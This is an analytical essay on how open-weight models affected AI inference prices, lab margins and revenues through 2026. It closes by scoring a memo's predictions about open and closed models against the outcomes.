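The price of matching GPT-3's score fell 29-fold in 19 months, and the price of matching GPT-4's fell about 200-fold in 23 months. Meta's open-weight models were the cheapest way to match GPT-3's score for more than a year, but every model that lowered the price of matching GPT-4's was closed. Epoch AI tracked 21 scores in all. By the end of the data, one of Google's small closed models was the cheapest way to reach 11 of them, and an open-weight model, usually Microsoft's Phi 4, was cheapest for the other ten. Prices would probably have fallen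 quickly even without open models, though Google might have charged more if nobody could download an alternative.

A single test can make a cheap model look better than it is. In June 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4's original score on HumanEval, a code-writing test, at less than a tenth of GPT-4's price, but it was a much weaker model overall.

Prices per token also make reasoning models look cheaper than they are, because these models write many more tokens to answer the same question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark at the lowest available prices in *The Price of Progress*. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions and 11.7-fold a year on competition maths. They estimated a 4.7-fold yearly fall for fixing software, but they had only 13 prices, too few to rule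 out a rise.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. Customers who always want the best model therefore pay more every year, even though last year's ability now sells for a fraction of its earlier price. The labs don't necessarily make more profit on their best models, since those models also need more compute to run.

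*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found a similar split in list prices. The price of the cheapest class of models halved about every 13 months, while flagship prices followed no clear trend. However, Du defined a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so flagship prices were bound to look fairly steady because any model that became much cheaper dropped out of the class.

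### Better hardware, better models and thinner margins

Open-weight models help show why prices fell. Any company with suitable chips can host one, so no host can charge much more than its costs for long. Gundlach and colleagues reasoned that when open models get cheaper, the cause is mostly better technology. If prices fall faster across all models than among open ones, the difference probably comes from closed labs accepting thinner margins. To account for better hardware, they used earlier research that found the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year.

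The table applies their method to each of the two benchmarks with enough data. The figures are yearly factors, so multiplying them gives the total.

| Cause of the price fall | Science questions | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better models and software | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Thinner margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Better models and software had the largest effect on both tests. The figures for margins are very uncertain. On the maths test, the 90% confidence interval is 1.9 to 11.3 for open models and 5.3 to 25.9 for all models. The intervals overlap so much that competition may have had no effect beyond that of technical progress.

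The method could also miss competition between companies that host the same open model. a16z, an investment firm, argues that rival low-cost hosts of Meta's and Mistral's models cut profit margins throughout the industry. In Epoch AI's data, for example, the price of Llama 2 13B fell from $0.35 to $0.22 per million tokens between December 2023 and April 2024, and that of Llama 2 7B fell from $0.20 to $0.13. The models hadn't changed, so the hosts must have found cheaper ways to run them or accepted less profit. Closed labs seldom cut the price of an existing model, and usually release a new, cheaper one instead. Gundlach and colleagues found only one closed model whose price changed after launch.

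"Better models and software" covers both smaller models and faster inference, and GPT-3's price history helps separate the two. In November 2021, GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, cost $60 per million tokens. By July 2024, Llama 3.1 8B cost $0.10, 600 times less, and scored 71% on MMLU, compared with GPT-3's 43.9%. The cost of producing a token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so the smaller size accounts for about a 22-fold fall. Hardware, faster inference and thinner margins account for the remaining 27-fold. OpenAI had already cut GPT-3's price to a third by September 2022, before LLaMA existed.

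Some evidence suggests that open models put direct pressure on closed labs' prices. Du's statistical test places the main turning point in May 2024, when DeepSeek offered its open-weight V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens. In July, OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini at $0.15. The similar price suggests that OpenAI may have been responding to DeepSeek, but Du's test uses only about 60 prices, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in the same month as V2, so the test can't separate the two models' effects.

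DeepSeek went further in January 2025 by charging $0.55 per million input tokens for R1, when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Epoch AI described R1 as rivalling o1. Du concludes that o1's price reflected OpenAI's market power rather than its costs. R1's price was sustainable, since by DeepSeek's own figures, full-price sales would have brought in more than six times the rent on its chips. But o1 may have cost more to run than R1, and OpenAI hasn't published its costs.

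### Where the tokens go

By July 2026 many companies were buying the cheap models. Axios reported that Chinese models held the top five places by weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. The five came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, and all were open-weight.

OpenRouter's users aren't typical. Epoch AI called its rankings "kinda misleading" because most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter. They can use Anthropic's own apps and services, or buy through a cloud company. A marketplace for switching between models also attracts developers who compare prices. The rankings count tokens instead of revenue. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work. A model priced 50 times lower would have to produce 50 times as many tokens to bring in the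 same revenue. But OpenRouter also can't count the use of open models that companies run on their own machines.

Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, provides stronger evidence. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August 2026 that it was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. The comparison excludes ChatGPT, and five months is a long time in this market, but one host was still handling an enormous amount of work. They think this is a recent change, and that nobody did economically valuable work with R1 in 2025, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding that made Anthropic rich.

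A large share of tokens can bring in a small share of revenue. Processing 40 trillion tokens a day would bring in about $4.4 billion a year at an assumed average price of 30 cents per million. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue running at $105 billion a year.

### What closed labs still charge for

That figure comes from You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, who extrapolated recent revenue to a full year. The same measure was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. In late July, Axios (2026) reported an estimate of about $120 billion, with Anthropic earning about 60% of it. No accounting difference could explain this fifty-fold rise, but Anthropic and OpenAI do count revenue differently. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI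 records only its own share.

Other companies whose main business is developing models earn far less. You and Bye estimate that each of them, including the Chinese labs and Mistral, earned less than $1 billion a year in late 2025 or 2026. Du reports that DeepSeek's market share reached 13% within 18 months while OpenAI's fell from 65% to 34%, but these can't be shares of revenue, because even at the start of 2026, 13% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned would have been almost $4 billion.

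Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), the company earned that amount in the first half of the year, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge for notes that had risen in value. Leaving out staff shares and charitable gifts, its operating margin rose from −13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second.

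Anthropic's third quarter was weaker. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion, but the margin fell to 11%. Mowshowitz mainly blames the lower margin on OpenAI, whose models had improved relative to Anthropic's, and on customers' dislike of some Claude models. Cheap open models could also have hurt the margin, since Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic nearly $10 billion in the quarter, about 60% of its revenue.

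Stock market investors still valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, on 19 November, the Associated Press reported. They were betting that the company could charge for its lead for many years. Anthropic needs them to be right because, according to Mowshowitz, it has promised to spend about $800 billion on compute.

Customers pay partly for the software around the model. A coding agent needs a program, often called a harness, that lets the model read files, run commands and check its own work. Cloutier and colleagues credit Anthropic with being the first to get both right, in Claude Code, which became generally available in May 2025. They say GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 but was no better to use because OpenAI's coding software was cruder. A company that hosts an open model doesn't automatically have such a product, though it can build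 one.

Customers who build their own products have more reason to look for a cheaper model. Soon after Claude Code's release, The Information reported that Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, was trying to reduce its dependence on Anthropic's models to improve its profit margins. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing even one could hurt the company.

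The timing of Anthropic's growth suggests that customers pay mostly for new abilities. You and Bye link the acceleration in 2026 to Opus 4.5, which made coding agents reliable enough for many companies to use. They argue that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many businesses have yet to adopt them. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but open models would probably then match the best closed ones within a year and take much of the new business.

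### The weights that Google and OpenAI gave away

Sernau wanted Google to publish the weights of some of its smaller models. Google did so in February 2024 with Gemma, in versions with about 2 and 7 billion weights. Google said it had built Gemma with the same research and technology as its Gemini models, but it kept Gemini's weights private. Nobody has shown that the memo influenced the decision to release Gemma. Meta and Mistral had already released good small models, which gave Google enough reason to release its own.

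OpenAI took longer. In January 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that he personally thought the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. He added that not everyone there agreed and that it wasn't their highest priority. On 5 August OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It reported that the larger one came close to its o4-mini model in reasoning. Two days later it released GPT-5, a stronger model, without publishing the weights.

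Google and OpenAI both gave away models well below their best. A closed lab loses little by doing this, because other open models are already pushing the price of models at that level down towards the cost of running them. It also gives developers who want their own copy an alternative to Chinese models. Anthropic has kept Claude's weights private and has still grown faster than OpenAI, so a closed lab doesn't have to publish weights to do well.

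Nvidia, which profits from chip sales no matter who trains the models, was also rapidly expanding its Nemotron family of open models in July 2026, Axios reported. In the same week, Thinking Machines, started by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model that customers can adapt to their own needs.

### Meta's change of course

Meta, by contrast, backed open models. In a July 2024 essay, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg argued that open models protect users' privacy, that outside scrutiny makes them safer, and that a broad community would help improve Meta's own models. He also pointed out that Meta didn't sell access to its models, so giving them away wouldn't reduce its income as it would a closed lab's.

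Meta's position among open developers then weakened. Cloutier and colleagues write that Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, soon ended the momentum that R1 had given open models. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Meta also reportedly discussed abandoning the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, for a closed one. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Epoch AI noted that month that the company apparently still planned to "eventually" offer open versions of its new generation.

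Sernau called Meta the one clear winner because outsiders worked on its models for free. But Meta's rivals could use most of that work too. Both llama.cpp and vLLM, for example, run Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models as readily as Meta's. Outsiders also did little to help Meta build better base models, which is where it fell behind. Meta would have had less reason to close its best model if free labour had kept it ahead.

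Meta may have gained in ways that are harder to measure. It earns its money from advertising, so cheaper inference lowers its costs, and its free Llama models forced other companies to charge less for weak models. Neither gain made Meta a leader in AI, and Meta hasn't published an estimate of what either was worth.

### The memo's commercial predictions

| Prediction | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
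| Customers won't pay for restricted models when free ones are comparable | Partly borne out | Older abilities became very cheap, but spending on closed models rose at a record rate |
| Tighter control of closed models makes open ones more attractive | Partly borne out | Companies like being able to adapt open models, but they complain about price more than about restrictions |
| Google will have to publish weights for small models | Borne out | Gemma, from February 2024 |
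| Open models will eclipse OpenAI unless it changes its stance | Wrong so far | OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, to more than $40 billion |
| Meta is the one clear winner | Wrong | Meta fell behind and closed its newest model |

The verdict on OpenAI is slightly unfair to Sernau, since OpenAI did change its stance a little when it released gpt-oss. But OpenAI earns its money from closed models, so this change is unlikely to have saved it.

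Usage restrictions seem to have put off fewer customers than Sernau expected. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Those customers paid for a restricted model and ignored the restrictions, even though they could have downloaded an unrestricted one.

There has been little chance to see how customers would respond to an open model as good as the best closed ones. The closest test came when Kimi K3.1 Pro led OpenAI's best model on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, before most large companies could have changed supplier.
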